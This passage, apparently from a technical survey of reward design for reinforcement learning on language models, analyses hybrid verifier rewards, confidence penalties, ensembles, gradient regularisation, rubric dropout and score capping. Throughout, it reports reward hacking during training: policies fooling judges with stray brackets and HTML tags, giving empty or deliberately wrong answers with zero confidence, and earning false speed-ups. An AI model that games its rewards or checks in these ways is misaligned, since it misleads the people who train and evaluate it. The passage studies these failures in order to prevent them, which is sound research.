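HERO's policy did not give up passes on the verifier to raise its learned score. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Tao and colleagues plot the share of training answers that the verifier accepted. That share levelled off at 75% to 78% with HERO, but reached only about 63% after 300 steps with the verifier alone.

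As the third row of the table shows, replacing the rules with a language model that still gives only a pass or a fail closed more than half of the 9.2-point gap on the hard-to-verify tests. It did not improve results on the easily checked ones, so a better verifier explains at most part of HERO's improvement.

When the training problems were also hard to verify, HERO's lead on the hard-to-verify tests was smaller, at 56.5% against 54.2% for the verifier alone. Tao and colleagues explain that the verifier then rejects every answer to many prompts, which weakens the signal. A designer would most want a finer score for those prompts.

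The results also vary between models. On one of the two hard-to-verify tests, HERO scored 12.2 points higher than the verifier with Qwen3-4B but 3.2 points lower with a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B. That test has only 250 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaged over both tests, HERO still scored higher than the verifier with OctoThinker-8B, at 32.6% against 30.3%.

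Adding the two rewards together gave almost no improvement over the verifier alone. Tao and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the verifier's reward. The best of these blends scored 58.7% on the easily checked tests and 61.4% on the 250-question test, compared with 58.3% and 61.0% for the verifier alone. They write that blending often destabilises training, though these scores don't show that. In a blend, a high enough learned score can lift a failed answer above a correct one. HERO prevents this by keeping the two kinds of answer in separate score ranges.

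Most of the benefit came from ranking the rejected answers. On the 250-question test, accuracy was 62.2% with no finer score, 65.2% when only accepted answers received one, 68.4% when only rejected answers did, and 73.2% when both did. The Gaussian click rewards showed the same pattern.

### When every answer fails

When every answer in a group fails, the verifier scores them all the same, so only the learned score determines the update. HERO limits the effect by keeping the learned score within a narrow range, but group-relative training can undo that limit.

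Suppose eight rejected answers have rewards spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the best of them has an advantage of 0.05, compared with 0.875 for a single pass among eight plain pass/fail rewards. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the best failure's advantage becomes about 1.43, whatever the width of the range.

Tao and colleagues trained with verl, an open-source library. By default, its code divides by the standard deviation plus a constant of only 0.000001, so the default undoes the narrow range. Setting `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` to False turns the division off, according to the library's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. Tao and colleagues don't report which setting they used.

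The reported results on prompt weighting are a clue to whether the division was on, but they don't settle it. The weight multiplies every reward in a group, so the division would cancel it too. Weighting reportedly raised accuracy by 1.2 points on the easily checked tests and by 3.8 on the 250-question test. If the division was on, the weighting did practically nothing and those gains are chance. If it was off, both the weighting and the narrow range worked as intended. A designer who copies HERO should turn the division off and log the size of the advantages in all-fail groups.

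Even then, HERO's stretching exaggerates small differences. If the reward model gives eight failures nearly identical raw scores, the formula still spreads them over the whole range. An earlier design from the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) avoids this by using a fixed curve:

$$r = \sigma(0.5\,s) + (c - 1)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Similar raw scores then get similar rewards. But rejected answers can earn anything from −1 to 0 and accepted ones anything from 0 to 1, so the ranges touch. If a typical pass earns 0.5 and a typical failure −0.5, a failure that reliably earns −0.01 beats any attempt with a success rate below 49%.

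Qwen's developers also divided by the standard deviation, but they largely avoided groups in which every answer failed. To do this, they kept only prompts that had two to five correct answers out of eight, and sampled 32 answers to each during training.

It is uncertain how well the reward model ranks failures. Tao and colleagues measured how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one in the same group. The rate was 92% in the median group and 79% on average, but close to chance in 13.7% of groups. A model that does this well may still be poor at ordering wrong answers, which is all it does in an all-fail group. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may still exploit the model's biases within the ranges.

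A cautious designer could apply the finer score only in groups with at least one pass. In groups of up to ten with $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, one pass raises the mean above every failure's score, so every failure gets a negative advantage. The learned score then affects only how strongly the update discourages each failure. This isn't guaranteed in larger groups. In a group of sixteen with one pass at 0.95, one failure at 0.05 and fourteen at −0.05, the mean is 0.019, so the update makes the highest-scoring failure more likely.

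### Right answers that the verifier rejects

Tao and colleagues present HERO partly as a remedy for correct answers that the rule-based check rejects. HERO gives such an answer a higher reward than other rejected answers if the reward model scores it higher, but the reward stays within the lower range set for rejected answers.

Suppose the checker accepts two answers in a group of eight and rejects six, but the rejected answer with the highest reward-model score is correct. Its advantage, before any division, is −0.25 under a pass/fail reward and about −0.20 under HERO, so HERO's update still makes the correct answer less likely, though slightly less strongly. A wrongly rejected answer gets a positive advantage mainly when the checker rejects the whole group, and in such groups the policy can also gain by fooling the reward model.

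Rule-based verifiers can reject many right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three of them on a varied set of questions, and they accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers. Replacing the rules with a learned verifier is also risky. In one of the study's training runs, the learned verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's judgement after about 200 steps.

A large general model may be a safer replacement. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave the right verdict in 95% of 168 test cases. It also reports that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), rules still decide every reward, and a language model only estimates how often those rules reject right answers. A designer could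 log that estimate and use it to decide whether to repair the verifier before adding a finer score.

### Normalising the two scores separately

In groups with both passes and failures, a narrow range gives the finer score little influence on which correct answers the policy learns to prefer. If half the answers pass, the standard deviation is about 0.5. After dividing by it, a pass and a failure are about 2 apart, while the best and worst passes are only 0.2 apart.

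*SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to design analog circuits, computes two advantages. One compares the validity of proposed actions across the whole group. The other compares measured performance only among designs that the simulator could measure. Each advantage has its own mean and standard deviation, and the trainer then combines the two advantages.

*PAPO* (2026) does something similar for reasoning. It computes one advantage from correctness, normalised over the whole group, and another from a rubric-based score of the reasoning, normalised over only the correct answers, then adds the two. This is meant to stop the policy from earning reward for well-presented wrong answers, a form of hacking the paper reports. However, a group with no correct answers produces no update, so PAPO loses the signal that helped HERO most.

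Separate normalisation can also put a right answer below a wrong one. In a group of 16 with eight right answers, correctness contributes +1 to each right answer and −1 to each wrong one. If seven right answers tie on the rubric and the eighth scores even slightly lower, the rubric contributes −2.65 to the eighth. Its total is −1.65, so the update discourages it more than it discourages the wrong answers. Giving the rubric's advantage a small enough weight, or capping its magnitude below the gap between right and wrong, would prevent this.

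### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

The finer score can also come from the policy's own estimate of whether it is right. A pass/fail reward pays a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, so it gives the policy no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

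$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared penalty is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. Right answers earn between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, the same ranges as in the Qwen2.5-Math reward.

A policy could avoid the penalty altogether by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. To see whether this pays, suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Its expected reward is

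$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$, so honesty maximizes the expected reward for any answer. An honest policy's expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.01, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

This doesn't hold for every penalty that rewards honesty. A logarithmic penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, so an honest policy has an expected reward of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$.

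| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, squared penalty | Expected reward, logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a policy earns more from a deliberately wrong answer than from an honest attempt whose chance of success is below about 65%.

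Damani and colleagues derive the general condition that, at any stated confidence $q$, the penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most the reward for correctness. For the squared penalty, this difference is $1 - 2q$, which is never more than 1. For the logarithmic penalty, the difference grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, so no finite reward is large enough.

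The squared penalty only just meets the condition. If a designer halved the reward for correctness, an honest policy would earn $p^2 - 0.5p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%, so the policy would again earn more reward by giving deliberately wrong answers.

### What the confidence reward did in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often have good reason to doubt its answers. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

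| Reward used in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With squared penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| With logarithmic penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The squared penalty made stated confidence far more accurate with little or no loss in correct answers, since a difference of 0.9 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance. In a separate run on maths problems, calibration error was 0.10 with the penalty and 0.26 under pass/fail, and accuracy was again nearly the same. The penalty also improved calibration in repeats of the HotpotQA experiment with OLMo-2 and Qwen3 models.

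On HotpotQA, the logarithmic penalty gave the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but the model did not do so. It did in a toy task where it had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The prompt told the model that it could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was very unsure. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave that answer almost every time and its accuracy fell to zero, whereas with the squared penalty it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. Because the toy task combined low success rates with an explicit alternative to guessing, the HotpotQA result is weak evidence that the logarithmic penalty is safe on other tasks.

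Removing the reward for correctness caused the same failure on HotpotQA itself. Damani and colleagues took the model trained on pass/fail rewards and continued training it with only the squared penalty. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and accuracy fell to zero. When they applied the penalty only to the tokens that analysed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and calibration error was 0.08. Applying a finer score only to the part of the output it measures is therefore another way to protect the main task.

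Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.5 for declining to answer, compared with 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. Accuracy was 62.1%, but calibration error was still 0.31. Because this partial credit is guaranteed, declining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of success is below 50%. They warn that a policy may then stop attempting hard questions and never learn to solve them.

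The confidence reward does not fix the flat signal either. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are $-q^2$, and the update favours the least confident answers. This teaches the policy to state lower confidence on that question, but not how to answer it. Damani and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, so small differences in stated confidence had only a small effect.

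The stated confidence is also only as reliable as the verifier. If the verifier rejects a third of correct answers, a stated confidence of about 67% earns the highest expected reward, even when the answer is certain to be correct. Damani and colleagues found that verifier errors could make training unstable, so they kept only maths problems with numerical answers.

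## Averaging out sharp jumps in a learned reward model

When a learned reward model scores two equally good answers far apart, as Skywork V1 did with the two Wimbledon winners, the jump is an error. Training then seeks out the answers that the model overrates. A designer can combine several scores for each answer, steer the policy away from answers whose scores are unstable, or train a more stable reward model. (Grouping scores into steps is the subject of the next section.)

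### What an average removes

A trainer can use several methods to get more than one score for the same answer. *Dropout* switches off a random part of the reward model, so repeated scoring gives slightly different results. An *ensemble* uses several separately trained reward models. The trainer can also reword the answer and score each version.

If one of $k$ models has a jump that the others lack, averaging divides the jump by $k$. Errors that the models share don't shrink. Suppose each model's error has standard deviation $s$, and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average then has standard deviation

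$$s\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error by 23%, and no number of models reduces it by more than 29%. Rewording has a similar limit, because it removes only errors that depend on the wording. It wouldn't help with the answer "Robert Farah", because changing the name to "Novak Djokovic" changes the answer.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a short argument that averaging over dropout can't prevent reward hacking. Let $x$ be an image from the policy $p$, let $u$ be the random choice of which parts of the reward model to switch off, and let $r_u(x)$ be the resulting score. Since $u$ doesn't depend on the image, the expected reward is

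$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[r_u(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\tilde r(x)\big], \qquad \tilde r(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[r_u(x)\big]$$

The averaged score $\tilde r$ no longer contains any randomness, so it is another fixed reward, and the policy that maximises it always produces the image with the highest $\tilde r$. An earlier method for training image generators used dropout rates above 95%, and its images still collapsed onto a narrow set.

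Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean this loss of variety, which would happen even with a perfectly accurate reward. Their argument doesn't show that $\tilde r$ is as inaccurate as the original score, and $\tilde r$ may well have fewer false peaks. The lowest score in a fixed ensemble is also a fixed reward, so the practical question is which hacks each way of combining scores fails to prevent.

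### Mean, median and minimum

Suppose three reward models score four answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hack that fools one model | 9, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack that fools two models | 9, 9, 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Better answer that one model underrates | 6, 6, 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The mean ranks the first hack above the honest answer because one large error outweighs two correct scores. The median and the minimum both rank the honest answer higher. If two of the three models score a hack too highly, the median fails but the minimum still works. However, the minimum also ranks the better answer below the ordinary honest one.

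Taking the minimum can also make the ensemble behave like a single model. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change how well a model fits its training data. One model may therefore score every answer to a prompt far lower than the other models do, and the minimum then always comes from that model. Subtracting each model's average score for the group of answers before taking the minimum avoids this.

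### What worst-case scoring costs

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the same caution to every reward that the true one might plausibly be. They start with a proxy reward and a reference policy, and assume that the proxy's correlation with the true reward is $r$ on the actions that the reference policy takes. They then train the policy to do well under the worst reward that fits this assumption. After rescaling the rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, this means maximising

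$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{\text{proxy}}]^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy's actions, and the states it visits, depart from those of the reference policy. The first term is the part of the true reward that follows the proxy. The second is the most that the unrelated part could reduce the true reward. Worst-case scoring therefore gives the proxy less weight and penalises movement away from the reference policy.

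The table shows the true reward in five simulated tasks. The comparison method, ORPO, also penalises distance from the reference policy but optimises the unmodified proxy reward.

| Task | Reference policy | ORPO | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model training | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Pandemic response | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
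| Glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |

On the first three tasks, worst-case training improved on the reference policy by 25% to 35% less than ORPO did. On the other two, it did better than ORPO. The comparison somewhat overstates the shortfall, because ORPO's setting was the one with the best true reward, which a designer normally can't measure.

Choosing $r$ badly does much more harm. In traffic control, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies with a higher true reward than the reference policy.

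The worst-case guarantee is also weak. On the rescaled rewards, the reference policy's worst-case score is 0, while the trained policies' worst-case scores ranged from −0.10 in language model training to −268 in traffic control. Judged by worst-case score, copying the reference policy would have been the best choice on every task. The true reward still improved, so the method's value here came from the penalty rather than the guarantee.

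Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble in the language model task, where the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward came from a much larger one. In this single small comparison, the ensemble reached the highest proxy reward of the three methods but the lowest true reward, 16.12. The ensemble baseline comes from a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues. According to its title, ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

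### Steering the policy towards flat regions

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward as it is and change how the policy moves. They subtract a penalty from the expected reward $J$:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \lambda\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

The gradient is large on the way up a narrow peak, where a small change in the policy's parameters changes the expected reward sharply, and stays small on a broad one. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, therefore steers training towards broad peaks.

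To apply the penalty, the trainer computes the policy gradient, moves the parameters a small step along it and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients gives the direction that reduces the penalty. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths runs, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

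Their theory links flatness to accuracy in three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where small parameter changes cost little reward.
2. At a flat maximum, two similar answers from the policy rarely get very different scores.
3. If the true reward changes slowly between similar answers, a large score gap between two of them must be an error.

The last step has an explicit bound. A reward model trained on comparisons turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer, and its loss measures how badly those probabilities fit real preferences. Let $P$ be the chance that two answers from the policy lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ in score by more than $K$. If the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $K$ is greater than $L\delta$, then

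$$\text{loss of the reward model} - \text{loss of the true reward} \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

With $K = 4$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, the extra loss is at least 0.026. For comparison, random guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

The bound shows that sharp gaps mean the reward model is wrong, but a reward model without them can also be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could favour a flat region where the scores are wrong. The second step also assumes that the reward model's slope changes gradually, which rules out a true jump, and that the policy adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to a continuous action. Language models choose among discrete tokens, and their randomness varies. If a language model puts all its probability on one answer, its gradient is zero whatever the reward, so a small gradient may only mean that the policy has stopped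 exploring.

The third step fails for exact rewards with a real threshold. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward in a reasoning task could be nonzero for only one answer, which would make it discontinuous.

### Gradient regularisation against a KL penalty

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, the reward came from a reward model trained on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences. GPT-4.1-Nano then compared the policy's answers with reference answers. On GSM8K, the reward came either from rules or from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and rated each attempt from 1 to 5.

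| Test and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy with rules, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy with rules, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy with judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
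| GSM8K accuracy with judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty performed best in every comparison, with the largest margin where the reward was easiest to exploit. Without a penalty, the policy learned to write excess brackets and new HTML tags that caused the judge to make errors. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In the 0.5B model's run with the judge, the gradient grew as the reward hacking began.

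The penalty didn't make up for a poor judge, however. The 0.5B model reached 41.0% with the judge and the penalty, compared with 52.1% with the rules and no penalty. All the models were small, and on GSM8K only the 0.5B results average several runs.

Ackermann and colleagues also offer an explanation for *reference resets*, the periodic updates to the KL penalty's reference model that DeepSeek-R1 used. In their runs on summarising Reddit posts, the gradient shrank after the reward levelled off, and the reward model's loss fell with it. Each reset therefore started from a policy whose outputs the reward model scored more accurately. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and weakening the KL penalty instead did not match this. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, resets made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

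### Hiding part of a rubric at each step

With *Rubric Dropout*, the trainer hides a random share of the grading criteria at each step, the same ones for every answer in a group. The answers must share the remaining criteria so that identical answers always get the same score. If the trainer instead kept three of six criteria at random for each answer separately, two identical answers that each meet three of the six could score differently. One could score 3 out of 3 and the other 0 out of 3, and group-relative training would reinforce the first and discourage the second.

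GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' answers during training on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to two other question sets, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Without dropout, the 8B model's HealthBench-Hard score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

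| Model and test | No dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The ResearchQA gains are larger and more convincing than those on HealthBench-Hard. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The only repeat, a second 4B medical run with 50% of the criteria hidden, scored 23.1%, which eliminates the 3-point gain in the table. Hiding 60% of the criteria gave the 8B model a slightly lower HealthBench-Hard score than hiding none.

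Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% hidden and 16.4 points with 50% hidden. The peaks were all between 67% and 70%, so stopping any of these runs near its peak would have helped more than dropout did. Stopping there requires a reliable second judge during training, and here the stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

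Hiding criteria independently works poorly when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria all reward clear headings and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* groups similar criteria and hides each group as a whole, which raises this to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of model and test. But the 2.8-point gain depends on the weak repeat run, and in the earlier pair of runs block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

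### Why hiding criteria can help when averaging does not

Jena and colleagues' argument seems to apply here too. *Rubric Dropout* proves that, averaged over the random subsets, each answer's lead over the rest of its group is proportional to its lead under the full rubric. The paper attributes any benefit to the added noise, which may slow the policy's progress towards shortcuts that exploit a single criterion, but it presents this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

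The proof covers the advantage before group-relative training divides it by the standard deviation, and that division can change the result. Suppose a group has two answers: a hack that meets only a 6-point criterion, and an honest answer that meets only the other five criteria, worth 1 point each. With the full rubric, the hack scores 6 and the honest answer scores 5, so the hack's advantage after the division is +1 at every step.

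If the trainer keeps three of the six criteria, the 6-point one is kept half the time. The hack wins 6 to 2 when that criterion is kept and loses 3 to 0 when it is dropped. The division turns each win into +1 and each loss into −1, so the hack's average advantage is zero, whereas averaging the raw point gaps would still favour the hack. If the trainer keeps four criteria, as at a 30% rate, the average advantage is +0.33.

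Dropout followed by this division therefore works somewhat like a vote, in which how often an answer wins matters more than by how much. The result for the three reward models above would also change if the trainer picked one model at random for each group. The hack with scores of 9, 0 and 0 has a higher mean than the honest answer but would lose to it two times out of three. The image generators in Jena and colleagues' argument learn by differentiating through the reward, with no comparison inside a group, so for them dropout only averages.

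No experiment has tested this explanation. Training with rubric dropout but without the division would test it directly. If the explanation is right, it also implies a risk, because a vote reduces the influence of any criterion the designer deliberately weighted heavily, such as one against dangerous medical advice. *Rubric Dropout* suggests never hiding such criteria but does not test this.

### Training a reward model to be stable

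Repeated scoring makes every training step more expensive, so several projects build the stability into the reward model. *reWordBench* (2025) adds a penalty for scoring an answer $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ differently. With $x$ as the prompt, $s$ as the target score and $\alpha$ as the strength of the penalty, the reward model minimises the average of

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

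Reward models trained this way also became more robust to changes other than paraphrasing.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) compares averaging with training that penalises inconsistent scores, for models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction. Averaging the scores over reworded instructions reduced the errors but left some inconsistent rankings and required several queries per score. The training improved both consistency and accuracy without extra queries afterwards.

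A Lipschitz constraint is a more general approach that limits how fast the score can change. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a soft version for models that score images of a task in progress. For each pair of nearby moments, it divides the relative change in reward by the relative change in state and penalises the squared difference between this ratio and 1. This discourages both spikes and flat stretches, and it would also blur a real threshold, such as the moment when a gripper closes on an object. The paraphrase penalty is safer in this respect because it ties together only answers that mean the same thing. It would not tie a correct proof to a version made wrong by changing one digit.

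Adversarial training searches for the false peaks directly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find answers that fool a reward model, then adds them to the model's training data. The resulting models were harder to hack and produced better policies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters on similarly hardened reward models. Compared with policies trained on the ordinary reward model, these policies tended to drift less from their starting point, and a language model judge preferred their answers. Increasing the strength of adversarial training from medium to high made no statistically significant difference to those preferences.

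*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against a simulated policy that samples several answers and keeps the high-scoring ones. The reward model learns to score that policy's answers low while still fitting the human preference data. The aim is a reward that a policy can maximise without a KL penalty. Such a reward can undervalue a good answer that is unlike anything in the preference data, as can the minimum of an ensemble.

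## Capping or rounding scores

A designer who can't retrain a reward model can still change how its scores turn into rewards. A *cap* stops the reward from rising once the score passes a threshold, so a policy gains little or nothing from pushing the score further. *Rounding* sorts scores into a few levels and gives every answer at the same level the same reward. Both restore some of the flatness that smoothing removes. Designers also apply them to measurements such as running time.

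### Turning a score into a chance of winning

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a soft cap called Preference as Reward (PAR). For each prompt, the trainer samples $M$ reference answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the reward model gives the policy's answer a score $r$ and the reference answers scores $r_{\text{ref}}^1, \dots, r_{\text{ref}}^M$, the reward is

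$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big)$$

For a reward model trained on comparisons, $\sigma$ of a score difference is a preference probability, so PAR estimates how often the policy's answer would beat a reference answer.

At the start of training, the policy's answers score about the same as the reference answers, which is where the sigmoid is steepest. Raising an answer's score from level with the reference to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 points above to 8 adds only 0.018. Fu and colleagues wanted the curve to flatten at high scores because they found those easier to exploit than low ones. In their runs, the estimated chance of winning tracked the judgments of a separate model, DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8, and the relationship weakened beyond that. A value of 0.8 corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference,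 so PAR can still add up to 0.2 to the reward for gains in the unreliable range.

Their main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic instead of a group average. The table shows results after one pass through the data. AlpacaEval compares the trained model's answers with the starting model's, correcting for length, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

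| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Reward model with the averaged weights of five models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

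The unchanged score is a weak baseline because the KL penalty was small (a coefficient of 0.005). In a separate test, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced the hacking, as did a plain ceiling on the score. PAR's lead over rescaling was modest after one pass but grew in the second, when PAR's win rate held steady while those of the rescaled score and the averaged model fell. Fu and colleagues say PAR barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so training doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment.

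Subtracting a reference score matters more than how many reference answers are used. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, but applying a sigmoid to the raw score without subtracting a reference did much worse.

### Why PAR does less for group-relative training

Fu and colleagues also tested PAR with other models and algorithms on a second dataset. With methods that use a critic, PAR sometimes prevented a complete collapse. With A2C, one such method, Gemma2-2B's win rate fell to 40% with the unchanged score but stayed near 74% with PAR. The differences were smaller under group-relative training. Llama3.1-8B finished at about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, while Qwen3-4B finished at about 81% with PAR and 84% without it. The test set has only 256 prompts, so Qwen3-4B's 3-point gap could be due to chance.

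*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* suggests that PAR helps mainly by giving the critic smaller numbers to predict. The paper's theorem on this point is weak evidence because it only limits the variance of the discounted reward to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is a million at the paper's discount factor of 0.999.

Dividing by the standard deviation, which undoes HERO's narrow ranges, may be another reason. If half the answers in a group score 4 points above the reference and half score 6 points above it, PAR gives them rewards of 0.982 and 0.998. After the division, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as without PAR. With a hard ceiling, by contrast, the rewards are equal if every answer in the group is above it, and the policy doesn't change. A trainer who wants a soft cap to work in group-relative training would therefore need to skip the division.

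### A cap that moves with the scores

Although clipping is a kind of cap, the clipped score in the table above failed completely, probably because its limits followed the running mean. As the policy learned to raise its scores, the mean rose, and the upper limit rose with it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used a similar clip when they trained a model to write fast GPU kernels. Their basic reward is the speed-up, meaning the running time of a reference kernel divided by that of the new one. They subtract the mean $\mu$ of the rewards, divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ and clip the result:

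$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma_r},\, -k,\, k\right), \qquad k = 1.5$$

The paper justifies the value of $k$ by saying that a kernel 1.5 times as fast as the PyTorch reference is already a significant achievement. But the formula caps the reward at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which can correspond to a very different speed.

Suppose seven kernels in a group of eight have genuine speeds of 0.8 to 1.4 times the reference speed, in steps of 0.1, and the eighth has a false speed of 18 times the reference. If we compute the mean and standard deviation from this group, the clip takes effect at 11.6 times the reference speed. The table shows the resulting advantages.

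| Reported speed-up | No limit | Clipped at 1.5 standard deviations | Clipped, then normalised again | Fixed cap at 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (false) | +2.64 | +1.50 | +2.64 | +1.53 |
| 1.4 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.29 | +1.09 |
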